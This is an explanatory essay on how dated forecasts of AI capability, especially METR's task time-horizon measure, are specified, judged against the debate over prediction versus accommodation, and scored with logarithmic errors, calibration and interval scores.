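# Falsifiable forecasts of AI capability trends: how dated predictions are made, scored and judged

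## What a dated forecast of AI capability contains

A dated forecast of AI capability is a claim about how well AI systems will do on some measure by a given date. People make such forecasts about test scores, AI companies' revenue and the pace of AI research itself. Since 2025, many have been about the length of task that an AI system can complete on its own. The date lets other people check the claim later, but only if the forecaster worded it clearly enough.

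For example, a forecaster might write in January 2026, "The best 50% time horizon will be at least 16 hours by 31 December." An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, here 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The figures most people quote come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems.

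The sentence gives a quantity, a threshold and a date, but it lacks a probability, a source and a condition. A forecaster who wanted to be held to it would have to add all three and write, for example, "There is a 70% probability that by 31 December 2026 METR will have reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for some AI system, provided that METR still reports a figure comparable to the present one." As of 4 December 2026, every forecast due at the end of the year is formally open.

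### The quantity

If the forecaster had written only that AI would handle 16-hour jobs by December, two readers could disagree about the same evidence, one pointing to an agent that ran overnight and the other to a job it botched. Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, includes a test for this problem in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The test, named after the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, is whether a clairvoyant given the question could say definitively if the event happened. A question about "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) does badly on this test, and *Best practices for question writing* gives the term as an example of an ambiguous one.

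Ordinary words can also make a forecast hard to judge. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that, although the bet had a price and a deadline, it was unclear near the end of 2021 how to settle it. Nobody had defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to step in.

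The time horizon does better because it is measured by a set procedure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a trading simulator, ideally thirtyfold, by writing custom code for graphics processors. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience were timed on most of the tasks, and the length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times.

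AI systems then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and software marked the attempts. The longer a task takes humans, the less often an AI system succeeds at it. For each system the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and the fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve equals 0.8. With natural logarithms, that length is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1.

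A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports time horizons at 80% reliability that are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A forecast that omits the reliability level is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about five. That is more than the statistical error in a single measurement, which is often a factor of two in either direction according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A question on the prediction market Manifold, *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, sets the threshold at 3 hours with 80% reliability. If the 2025 ratio held, that would be about as demanding as 12 to 18 hours at 50%.

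A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while those for computer use that depends on vision are 40 to 100 times lower. The human times also come from people new to the project. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

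Even within the task suite (the fixed set of tasks METR uses to measure a time horizon), the 50% success rate is an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A forecast also needs rules for what counts as "best", because the same model could pass 16 hours in one setup and miss it in another. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which takes its question about 2026 progress from a forecasting survey, excludes systems that make several attempts and use an automatic grader to choose among them, because human engineers have no such grader. It also excludes runs that cost more in computing than a human would earn for the same task.

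### The threshold and the growth it implies

The forecast "The time horizon will grow a lot" is compatible with almost any outcome. If the forecast instead says the time horizon will reach 16 hours, a result of 15 hours is a miss. Readers also need a view of how fast the time horizon grows to judge how bold that number is.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of 13 leading models from 2019 to early 2025 against their release dates. The line ran from GPT-2, at about two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes, and on a logarithmic scale it was fairly straight. The best time horizon had doubled approximately every seven months. (The revised paper gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.) Growth of this kind follows the formula

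H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t the time elapsed and d the *doubling time*, the time in which the best measured time horizon doubles. From March 2025 to December 2026 is 21 months. With H₀ = 50 minutes and d = 7 months that makes exactly three doublings, so H = 50 × 2³ = 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes. Reaching 16 hours instead takes log₂(960/50) ≈ 4.3 doublings in the same 21 months, one every 4.9 months. Seen from March 2025, then, the invented forecast is a bet that growth will speed up.

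The forecast looked much less bold by January 2026, because later models had scored above the old trend line and the starting point, H₀, had moved. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the same seven-month doubling time gives about 12 hours at the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) starts from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, assumes a little less than two doublings a year, and gets somewhat less than 20 hours. A forecast that says only "the seven-month trend will continue" fits all of these answers. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* avoids the problem by fixing the starting point (GPT-5, 2.28 hours, early August 2025) and listing the doubling time needed to reach each threshold: about 7 months for 8 hours, 4.5 for 16 and 3.7 for 24.

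In 2025, METR made its own forecasts from the trend, and some are easier to check than others. The paper's extrapolation specifies a quantity, a threshold and a range of dates. It puts a time horizon of one month of work, counted as 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. (The revision moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2031.) The announcement on METR's newsletter, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, predicts that in under five years AI agents will complete "a large fraction" of software tasks that now take people days or weeks. This is harder to check because "a large fraction" has no stated threshold.

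In the same announcement, METR was fairly confident of between one and four doublings a year. Starting from 50 minutes, the formula turns that range into anything from about 3 hours to about 107 hours in December 2026. The range was a sensible way to express uncertainty about a new measure, but it doesn't rule out much as a forecast for a single year.

The formula also explains why METR thought its long-range dates were fairly robust. If every measured time horizon were ten times too high, the true trend would lag the measured one by log₂10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about two years at seven months each. That error is tolerable in a five-year forecast but would be far too large for one due in eleven months.

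### The date and the probability

Without a date the forecast can never fail, since its author can always ask for more time. A single date may not be enough, because METR publishes a model's figure on a different day from the model's release. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some releases; GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both on its list of models without a time horizon. The August question on Manifold counts any model released by 31 August and allows two more months for the measurement. The invented forecast counts only what METR has reported by 31 December. If a model with a 20-hour time horizon came out on 15 December and METR published the number in February, the invented forecast would be wrong as worded, but right if it also allowed two more months for the measurement.

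The probability is the part people most often leave out. A forecast that says "could reach 16 hours" cannot be proved wrong, and one that says "will" doesn't show whether the writer was nearly certain or thought it slightly more likely than not. The drawback of giving a number such as 70% is that one result cannot show it was wrong. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes outcomes across many questions.

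A forecaster can convey more about a single question by giving a *predictive distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* approximates one with a series of thresholds. At one point, traders there gave a 92% chance to a time horizon of more than 10 hours, 71% to more than 16, 45% to more than 21 and 23% to more than 32. The 71% alone would not show how surprised those traders would have been by a result of 40 hours.

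### The source and the condition

If the forecast names no source, each side can pick the test that suits it. When METR's researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models of the same period. Naming METR as the source removes most of this ambiguity, but METR revises its own figures. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it moved to a larger task suite and changed its estimates for many existing models. A careful forecaster therefore also names the version, TH1 or TH1.1, or says that whatever headline figure METR publishes will count. It also helps to name a judge. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the final word on the survey question about doubling times.

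The condition covers what happens if the source stops being usable, which is a real risk for this measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours, the invented threshold, were unreliable with its current tasks. Earlier, when the longest measured time horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes, a LessWrong post by Nikola reported a very rough poll of about a dozen METR staff. On average they gave a 68% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026, on condition that METR was still reporting something analogous to the existing metric. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer at all. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate of about 41% that METR would publish a comparable figure above 16 hours, well below the 68% that a reader who missed the condition would assume.

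Forecasting sites have rules for such cases. *Resolution* means deciding a forecast's outcome by rules set beforehand. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, such as that a data source would keep its method. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score. Bosse and colleagues put the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus at roughly 8%, so the 40% that METR's staff implied for their own measure is unusually high. Manifold's August question becomes void if METR's later tests are too different to compare with those of mid-2025. The survey question instead carries over to a new task suite if the suite is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, which somebody will have to judge.

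### Four kinds of forecast

People arrive at these numbers in different ways. An *extrapolated trend* is a formula fitted to past measurements and run forward, which is how METR got its date for one-month tasks. The forecaster uses judgement to choose the data and the curve, then calculates the rest. An *elicited judgement* is a probability or a value that somebody gives when asked, using whatever they know. The poll of METR's staff is a small example. A larger one is the yearly survey that AI Futures Project announced with the group AI Digest in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It had questions on test scores, revenue and public opinion, and a closing date of 25 January. Metaculus forecasts are also elicited judgements, since users state probabilities directly and the site combines them.

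In *bets and markets*, forecasters risk something, even if only play money, as on Manifold, and the trading price serves as the probability. A *scenario* is a story with dates. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, in which the automation of AI research causes a surge in capabilities. It combines many interdependent forecasts, and anyone scoring it must first identify which ones have a measurable quantity and a date.

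These kinds of forecast overlap a good deal. Cotra's forecast was a personal judgement that began from an extrapolated line. Manifold's question on doubling times copies one from the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey's first edition as a way of tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, calls METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Naam, a critic of these forecasts, also observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many of the famous charts of coming AI progress draw on METR's concept and data. When a survey, a market and a scenario agree about the end of 2026, some of that agreement probably comes from METR's chart, so it would be a mistake to count them as three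 independent opinions.

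## Why a forecast made in advance counts for more than a curve fitted afterwards

Anyone who has METR's published results can find a curve that fits them. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) examine what such a fit is worth in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, using two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best time horizon is 5 hours in January. Penny forecasts that it will double every four months, which gives 14.1 hours in July. In July, METR reports 16 hours. Annie, who made no forecast, then fits a curve that passes exactly through both results, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

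Annie's curve fits better than Penny's, but her fit would have been just as good if METR had reported 8 hours, because she would then have announced a doubling time of 8.8 months. Building or adjusting a hypothesis to fit known data is called *accommodation*. Most people feel that Penny's near miss is worth more than Annie's perfect fit. Philosophers have argued about whether this feeling is right since at least the nineteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers the main positions.

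### Taking a risk

Popper (1963), in *Science as Falsification*, traces his interest in the question to Vienna in 1919. He once told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler had never seen the child, but he easily explained the case, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed this experience was now thousand-and-one-fold. He thought Adler could have explained any behaviour. In Adler's terms, a man who tries to drown a child and a man who risks his life to save the child both feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue.

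Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers could look for the shift during the eclipse of 1919, and they might have found nothing. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one where people without the theory would have expected something else. He also held that a theory is better the more outcomes it rules out. Penny's forecast is better than Annie's procedure by this standard, because a result of 6 hours or 40 hours would have counted against it, while Annie's procedure rules out nothing.

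According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that no evidence could make a theory even probable, and that a theory which survives its tests deserves only tentative acceptance. He is nevertheless often cited for the idea that a successful prediction makes a theory more likely to be true.

Imre Lakatos developed Popper's approach into a way of judging a whole series of theories. In his account, scientists keep a hard core of claims and adjust a "protective belt" of further assumptions when the data disagree. They may do this as often as they like, provided that each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact and that some of these predictions come true. The rule suits trend forecasts because people often revise them. Suppose a forecaster who expected the time horizon to double every seven months switches to four months after seeing the July result. Lakatos would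 not count the revision as progress just because it fits the July result better, but he would if the forecaster also predicted that the time horizon would reach 40 hours by the following January, and it did.

For Popper and Lakatos, a fact was novel if nobody knew it when the theory was built. Later writers, including Elie Zahar and John Worrall, proposed that a fact is novel if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory. Einstein then gets full credit for explaining the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades, because he didn't use it to construct his theory. Under this looser definition, the later data in a *backtest* can also count as novel. In a backtest, someone fits a forecasting method to early data and checks it on later data that they held back. But they have usually seen the later data, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out,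 a theorist who knows a result may tailor the theory to it without noticing. This can't happen with a dated forecast, because the result doesn't exist yet when the forecast is made.

### Putting a number on the evidence

Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was. How strongly it does so depends on the rival, and the usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the outcome was under one hypothesis than under the other:

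odds after the result = odds before × P(result | hypothesis 1) / P(result | hypothesis 2)

Hypothesis 1 is Penny's trend, which doubles every four months, and hypothesis 2 is a trend that doubles every seven months. Starting from 5 hours in January, the four-month trend gives 5 × 2^(6/4) ≈ 14.1 hours in July, and the seven-month trend gives 5 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 9.1 hours. Neither trend will hold exactly, so let each forecast be a bell curve on a scale of doublings, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The four-month trend then gives about a two-thirds chance of a result between 10 and 20 hours.

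The reported 16 hours is 0.82 doublings (1.64 standard deviations) above the seven-month forecast and 0.18 doublings (0.36 standard deviations) above the four-month one. The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2), which is 0.26 for the seven-month trend and 0.94 for the four-month trend. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.6 to 1 in favour of the four-month trend. Somebody who thought the two trends equally likely in January should now give the four-month trend a probability of 78%.

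Measurement error weakens the evidence further. If METR's figure can easily be off by a factor of two, that adds a second source of spread with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the combined spread is √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 doublings. Penny's forecast is as bold as before, but the same 16 hours now favours the four-month trend by only 1.3 to 1, and the 78% falls to 56%.

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the weather to explain why precise predictions test a theory more than vague ones. Suppose his theory of climate predicts rain at some point next April. Nobody will be impressed when it rains. Nor will they be impressed if he correctly predicts more rain in April than in May, even if the difference is highly statistically significant. If he predicts rain on seven days in April and gets exactly seven, they may think he was lucky. If he names the seven days and gets the inches of rain on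 each roughly right, they will start to think the theory has some merit. Each of these predictions is less likely than the one before to come true if the theory is false.

Many statements about AI progress, like the forecast of rain in April, are so likely to come true that their success is weak evidence. With the half-doubling spread, the four-month trend gives a 99.9% chance that the July figure will be above January's 5 hours, and the seven-month trend gives 96%. A correct prediction that the time horizon would rise therefore favours the four-month trend by only 1.04 to 1. METR's range of one to four doublings a year would do little better at distinguishing the two trends, since both fall inside it.

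### The case that the date is irrelevant

This calculation doesn't depend on when anyone stated the hypotheses. If Annie had proposed a four-month trend in July, after seeing the result, the ratio would still be 3.6 to 1. A number of philosophers conclude that the date of a prediction has no value as evidence, and that only the hypothesis's initial probability and its fit to the data matter. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions are well suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar".

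John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He explained that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before the data come in usually have some other reason for it. Penny may know, for instance, that AI companies are about to spend much more on training. Her hypothesis then rests on that reason as well as on the July result, while Annie's rests on the result alone. If Penny merely guessed, Keynes would say that guessing before the result came in adds no support to her hypothesis.

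Colin Howson made the point using prior probability, which is how probable a hypothesis was before the evidence. Suppose Annie had thought in January that the doubling time was equally likely to be any value from 3 to 10 months, in steps of a tenth of a month. Her figure of 3.6 would then have had a prior probability of 1 in 71. It looks weak in July because that probability was low and one measurement has not raised it far. The arithmetic would be the same whether she said all this in January or in July.

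Howson also used a simple example to show that data can support a hypothesis built to fit them, which some philosophers have denied. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion among the draws. This hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues calculated METR's seven-month doubling time from models that already existed, and it would be odd to say that those models are no evidence for it.

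There is a condition, however. In the urn, we know that each draw is independent and that the proportion stays the same. Worrall's theory of *conditional confirmation* is useful here. He holds that data used to set a free parameter support the resulting hypothesis only if there is independent support for the general theory behind it. The data behind the seven-month figure are good evidence about the rate of growth if growth is exponential. They don't by themselves show that it is. (A good fit to 13 models does give some support for that, because a straight line has only two adjustable numbers and the other points could have fallen well away from it.)

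Old evidence has also counted for a lot in the history of science. Astronomers had long known that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Worrall argues that this supports Copernicus because it follows naturally if the earth is a planet that overtakes others as it moves, whereas Ptolemy had to add extra circles to the planets' orbits to produce it. The historian Stephen Brush found that scientists gave no special credit for advance prediction when they assessed the bending of starlight, Popper's favourite case. Philosophers have had the same dispute over climate models, and Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue that prediction has no special advantage there.

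### Why the date can still be evidence

Advocates of prediction can accept the formula but disagree about what counts as evidence. Besides the July result, the evidence can include the fact that Penny named her figure without having seen that result. Paul Horwich argued that this extra fact is irrelevant, and that knowing someone *wanted* a theory to fit the data tells us no more than knowing that it does fit. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, replies that Horwich has only restated his conclusion, and gives a case where the extra fact clearly matters.

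Someone watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, writes down the apparently random results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. You would give that prediction a probability of about a half. Now suppose someone else writes down 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match the list exactly. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss close to one. Both cases have the same list of 100 results and the same 99 tosses.

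Correctly predicting 99 coin tosses in advance is evidence that the predictor's method works. Someone who was only guessing would succeed with a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if you had assumed that only one person in a trillion could foresee coin tosses, ability would now be a far better explanation than luck. Reading back the 99 results afterwards is not evidence of ability, because a person without it would also get every one right.

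Maher argues that scientists reason in this way, and his example is Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table. In 1871 the table had 62 elements and some gaps, and Mendeleyev described three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Other chemists were sceptical of looking for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands had tried it a few years earlier, somebody asked him whether he had thought of arranging them alphabetically. Then chemists discovered gallium, and after it scandium, each matching one of Mendeleyev's descriptions. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882 without waiting for the third. Two more elements on top of 62 were hardly a large addition to the data, so Maher thinks chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleyev had predicted them. (Historians still disagree about how much the timing mattered.)

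The effect has two limits that matter for trend forecasts. Maher's proof requires that we are unsure how reliable the method is, since otherwise a success gives us no new information about its reliability. Marc Lange added the second limit by changing the coin-toss example so that the first 99 results alternate strictly between tails and heads. Anyone can see that pattern, so you will trust the person who watched the tosses about as much as the person who predicted them. A series of time horizons that lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale is more like the alternating coin than the random one. A forecaster who correctly extends the line for six months has therefore shown little special ability, and less than one who correctly predicts that the line will bend.

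Worrall isn't persuaded that any of this makes timing itself matter. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account is best read as a less well formulated version of his own, in which how well evidence supports a theory depends on the logical relation between them. The disagreement matters less for readers of forecasts than it might seem. Most of those who deny that prediction has special value could still agree that an early date is a useful sign of something else, such as a sound method.

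Hitchcock and Sober are more specific about what the date is a sign of. All data contain some noise, and a curve with enough adjustable numbers will follow the noise as well as the trend. This is *overfitting*. As *Model Selection* explains, it's always possible to find a better-fitting model by giving up some simplicity. Such a curve looks excellent on the data it was fitted to and does badly on the next point. One remedy is a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data:

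score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. Suppose Annie replaces a straight line with a curve that has three more parameters. The curve scores higher only if it makes the existing data more than e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as the line does.

In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Penny bases her theory on the early part of the data and then predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data before she starts. If they arrive at the same theory, or if we can compute both theories' Akaike scores, it doesn't matter who made predictions. But often we don't know which curves they chose or how they chose them. Penny's success is then evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober don't claim to know which of these situations is more common in science. In public arguments about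 AI trends, readers often see only a finished chart, so for them a successful forecast is useful evidence against overfitting.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She says a hypothesis has passed a *severe test* if it would probably have failed had it been false. A test that uses known data can still be severe. If you calculate a class's average test score from the students' scores, your claim about the average comes entirely from the data, but it would be very unlikely to fit them if it were false.

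Searching through data until a pattern turns up can easily produce a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of Mayo's examples, a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to look strong by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Annie can similarly choose which models to include in her trend, where to begin and whether to let the line bend, so a single table of results can yield several doubling times. If she tried 20 combinations of these choices and showed us the neatest, we should expect a neat result whether or not the trend is real.

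### Preregistration

Preregistration addresses this problem. Before researchers collect their data, they deposit a dated document that states their hypothesis, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Anyone can then compare the published result with the plan. The researchers may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which hypotheses came first. Popper asked for something similar when he wrote that the criteria for refuting a theory "have to be laid down beforehand".

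A public record also makes it harder to lie about what was predicted in advance. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, describes a hypothetical scientist who passes off data she has already gathered as a successful prediction, which most people would call dishonest. The review notes that the pretence makes her more credible only if prediction supports a theory more than fitting the theory to known data does.

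A question on Metaculus or Manifold partly serves as preregistration for AI forecasts, because it records when the wording and the probabilities were set. But people can still make many forecasts and remember only the good one. If eight analysts publish doubling times of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 10 months, their forecasts for July range from 20 hours down to 7.6 hours. One of them will probably look prescient whatever METR reports, and people will share that analyst's chart. A dated forecast is therefore much more informative when it is listed with all the other forecasts the same person made, and preferably with their competitors' forecasts too.

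The forecaster's stated confidence in the number also matters. Eric Barnes argues in the Stanford article that we should ask what evidence led someone to endorse a theory publicly, regardless of how they built it. In his view, prediction comes in degrees, so Penny deserves more credit if she gave her four-month trend a probability of 90% than if she listed it among several possibilities at 30%.

### After a hit

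A successful forecast supports its hypothesis only against rivals that predicted something else. In the invented example, the result of 16 hours is evidence against a seven-month doubling time. But it barely distinguishes a four-month doubling time from doubling times of three or five months, which would have given 20 and 11.5 hours in July. Before allowing for measurement error, the result favours four months over three by about 1.2 to 1 and over five by about 1.5 to 1.

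The growth may not be exponential. If the time horizon rose by a steady 1.5 hours a month, it would go from 5 hours in January to 14 in July, almost exactly what Penny forecast. By the following January it would be 23 hours, against 40 on her trend. Her accurate July forecast is therefore no reason to prefer exponential growth over linear growth, and a reader who takes it as proof that the doubling will continue is assuming what matters most for the long run. Badly wrong theories can also make good predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ptolemy's astronomy among those with impressive records.

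Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy set off the events that fulfilled it. If AI companies worked harder on long tasks because a well-known forecast led them to expect that their rivals would soon master such tasks, the forecast would come true partly through its own influence.

### After a miss

Suppose METR had reported 7 hours in July instead of 16. Penny need not give up her trend. To get from "the doubling time is four months" to "METR will report about 14 hours", she also had to assume that the longest tasks on the test are as good a measure as the shorter ones, that the human times are accurate, and that METR tested the best model with a suitable *harness* (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions). Meehl wrote this kind of inference as

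(T and A and C) → O

where T is the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions, C the conditions of the test and O the expected observation. If O fails to appear, logic tells us only that at least one of T, A and C is false. This is the *Duhem problem*, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, and it means that a forecaster can nearly always blame something other than the trend.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame the measurement. *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015), a post on Mayo's blog, argues that if the eclipse observers of 1919 had found no bending of starlight, scientists would have blamed the difficulty of measuring so small an effect, and would have been entirely correct to do so. One set of photographs from the expedition to Sobral in Brazil appeared to contradict Einstein, but the astronomers threw it out after concluding that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror.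 Mayo regards this as a sound use of evidence, though another philosopher, Robert Hudson, thinks there was legitimate reason to question it.

Meehl admitted it was suspicious that researchers in his own field credited their theory when a prediction succeeded and blamed the auxiliary assumptions when it failed. He still thought a precise success supported the theory and the assumptions together, since it would be a strange coincidence if both were wrong and their errors cancelled. This argument is weaker for time horizons. If the seven-month trend is true, METR has to overestimate the trend's 9.1 hours by a factor of only 1.8 to report 16. When errors of a factor of two are common, that isn't much of a coincidence, so the likelihood ratio fell to 1.3.

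Popper judged an excuse for a failed prediction by whether it could be checked independently of the failure it explained. When chemists discovered that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape during burning, suggested that it had negative weight. They had no other reason to think so. If Penny blames the harness for the 7-hour result, her excuse can be tested, because it implies that the same model will get a much higher figure with a better harness, and METR can run the test again. It's also fair to ask whether she would have questioned the harness if the result had been 14 hours. A forecaster has a much stronger case in July if she wrote down in January which faults would excuse a miss.

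*Ok I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl and* (2026), a blog post on statistical modelling, suggests treating every model as imperfect and improving it through many small falsifications. For Penny, this would mean changing her four-month doubling time to a somewhat longer one after a bad result, without abandoning the assumption of exponential growth. That is sensible, provided she records the old forecast as a miss and puts a date on the new one.

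Meehl's answer was that a theory has to earn the right to be defended. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes a 1990 passage in which he says it's reasonable to protect a theory from an apparent failure when it has "lots of money in the bank", meaning a record of strong earlier successes. Even then, he allowed only adjustments that weren't ad hoc. By this standard, a forecaster whose dated predictions have repeatedly come close can ask for patience after one bad reading. Annie can't ask for the same patience, however well her curves fit, because she has never made a forecast that could have failed.

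## How a capability forecast is scored

Scoring a forecast means turning the gap between the prediction and the result into a number. If someone forecasts a time horizon of 24 hours for December 2026, the difference in hours is a poor measure of the error, because time horizons grow exponentially.

### Errors in doublings and in months

Suppose the best time horizon is 5 hours at the start of a year. One forecaster expects two doublings by the end of the year, which gives 20 hours, and another expects four, which gives 80. In fact there are three, and METR reports 40 hours. Both forecasters misjudged growth by one doubling, yet the low forecast is 20 hours out and the high one is 40 hours out. Measured in doublings, the two errors are the same size:

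error = log₂(outcome / forecast)

This is +1 for the low forecast and −1 for the high one.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, because case numbers also grow exponentially. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that an error on a logarithmic scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. A forecaster whose growth rate is wrong by one doubling a year will be off by one doubling after one year and two after two, so comparing the raw errors of one-year and two-year forecasts is unfair. When they rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of the models changed. The new scores penalized models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing the downturn after a peak. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the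 incidence of COVID-19* (2023) gives another reason to use logarithms, since a few forecasts of explosive growth would otherwise dominate the average.

An error in doublings converts easily into an error in time:

months early = doubling time × error in doublings

If METR reports 48 hours in December against a forecast of 24, and the time horizon has been doubling every four months, then it passed 24 hours in August, four months early. The forecaster may have expected a doubling only every seven months. On that trend the time horizon would not have reached 48 hours until the following July, so the 48-hour level came seven months early. Both statements are correct, and anyone who calls progress "four months early" should say which level they mean. (People who grade whole scenarios often use the *pace multiplier* instead, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed.)

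### Coverage and calibration

We can't tell from a single number how large an error the forecaster expected. Two invented forecasters, Nora and Walt, both give a median of 24 hours, so each thinks the result is equally likely to be higher or lower. Their predictive distributions are bell curves on a scale of doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings for Nora and 1.5 for Walt. Nora's 80% interval runs from about 15 to 37 hours, and Walt's from about 6 to 91.

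*Interval coverage* is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome, which should be about 80% for 80% intervals. *Calibration* extends this idea to all of a forecaster's probabilities. If she is well calibrated, the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check a series of predictive distributions, we can record the probability she gave each time to a result at or below the actual one. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If many are close to 0 or 1, the distributions were too narrow.

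Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% intervals for ten independent outcomes has a 12% chance of capturing six or fewer of them.

Calibration alone also can't identify the best forecaster. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated four weather forecasters over 10,000 rounds. One knew the current state of the atmosphere and used it ideally. Another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The other two issued faulty forecasts whose errors roughly cancelled out over many rounds. All four passed the calibration check for evenly spread numbers. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the *sharpest*, or most concentrated, of the calibrated forecasts.

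For intervals, a single formula can take account of both qualities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the interval score, which in its lower-is-better form is

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

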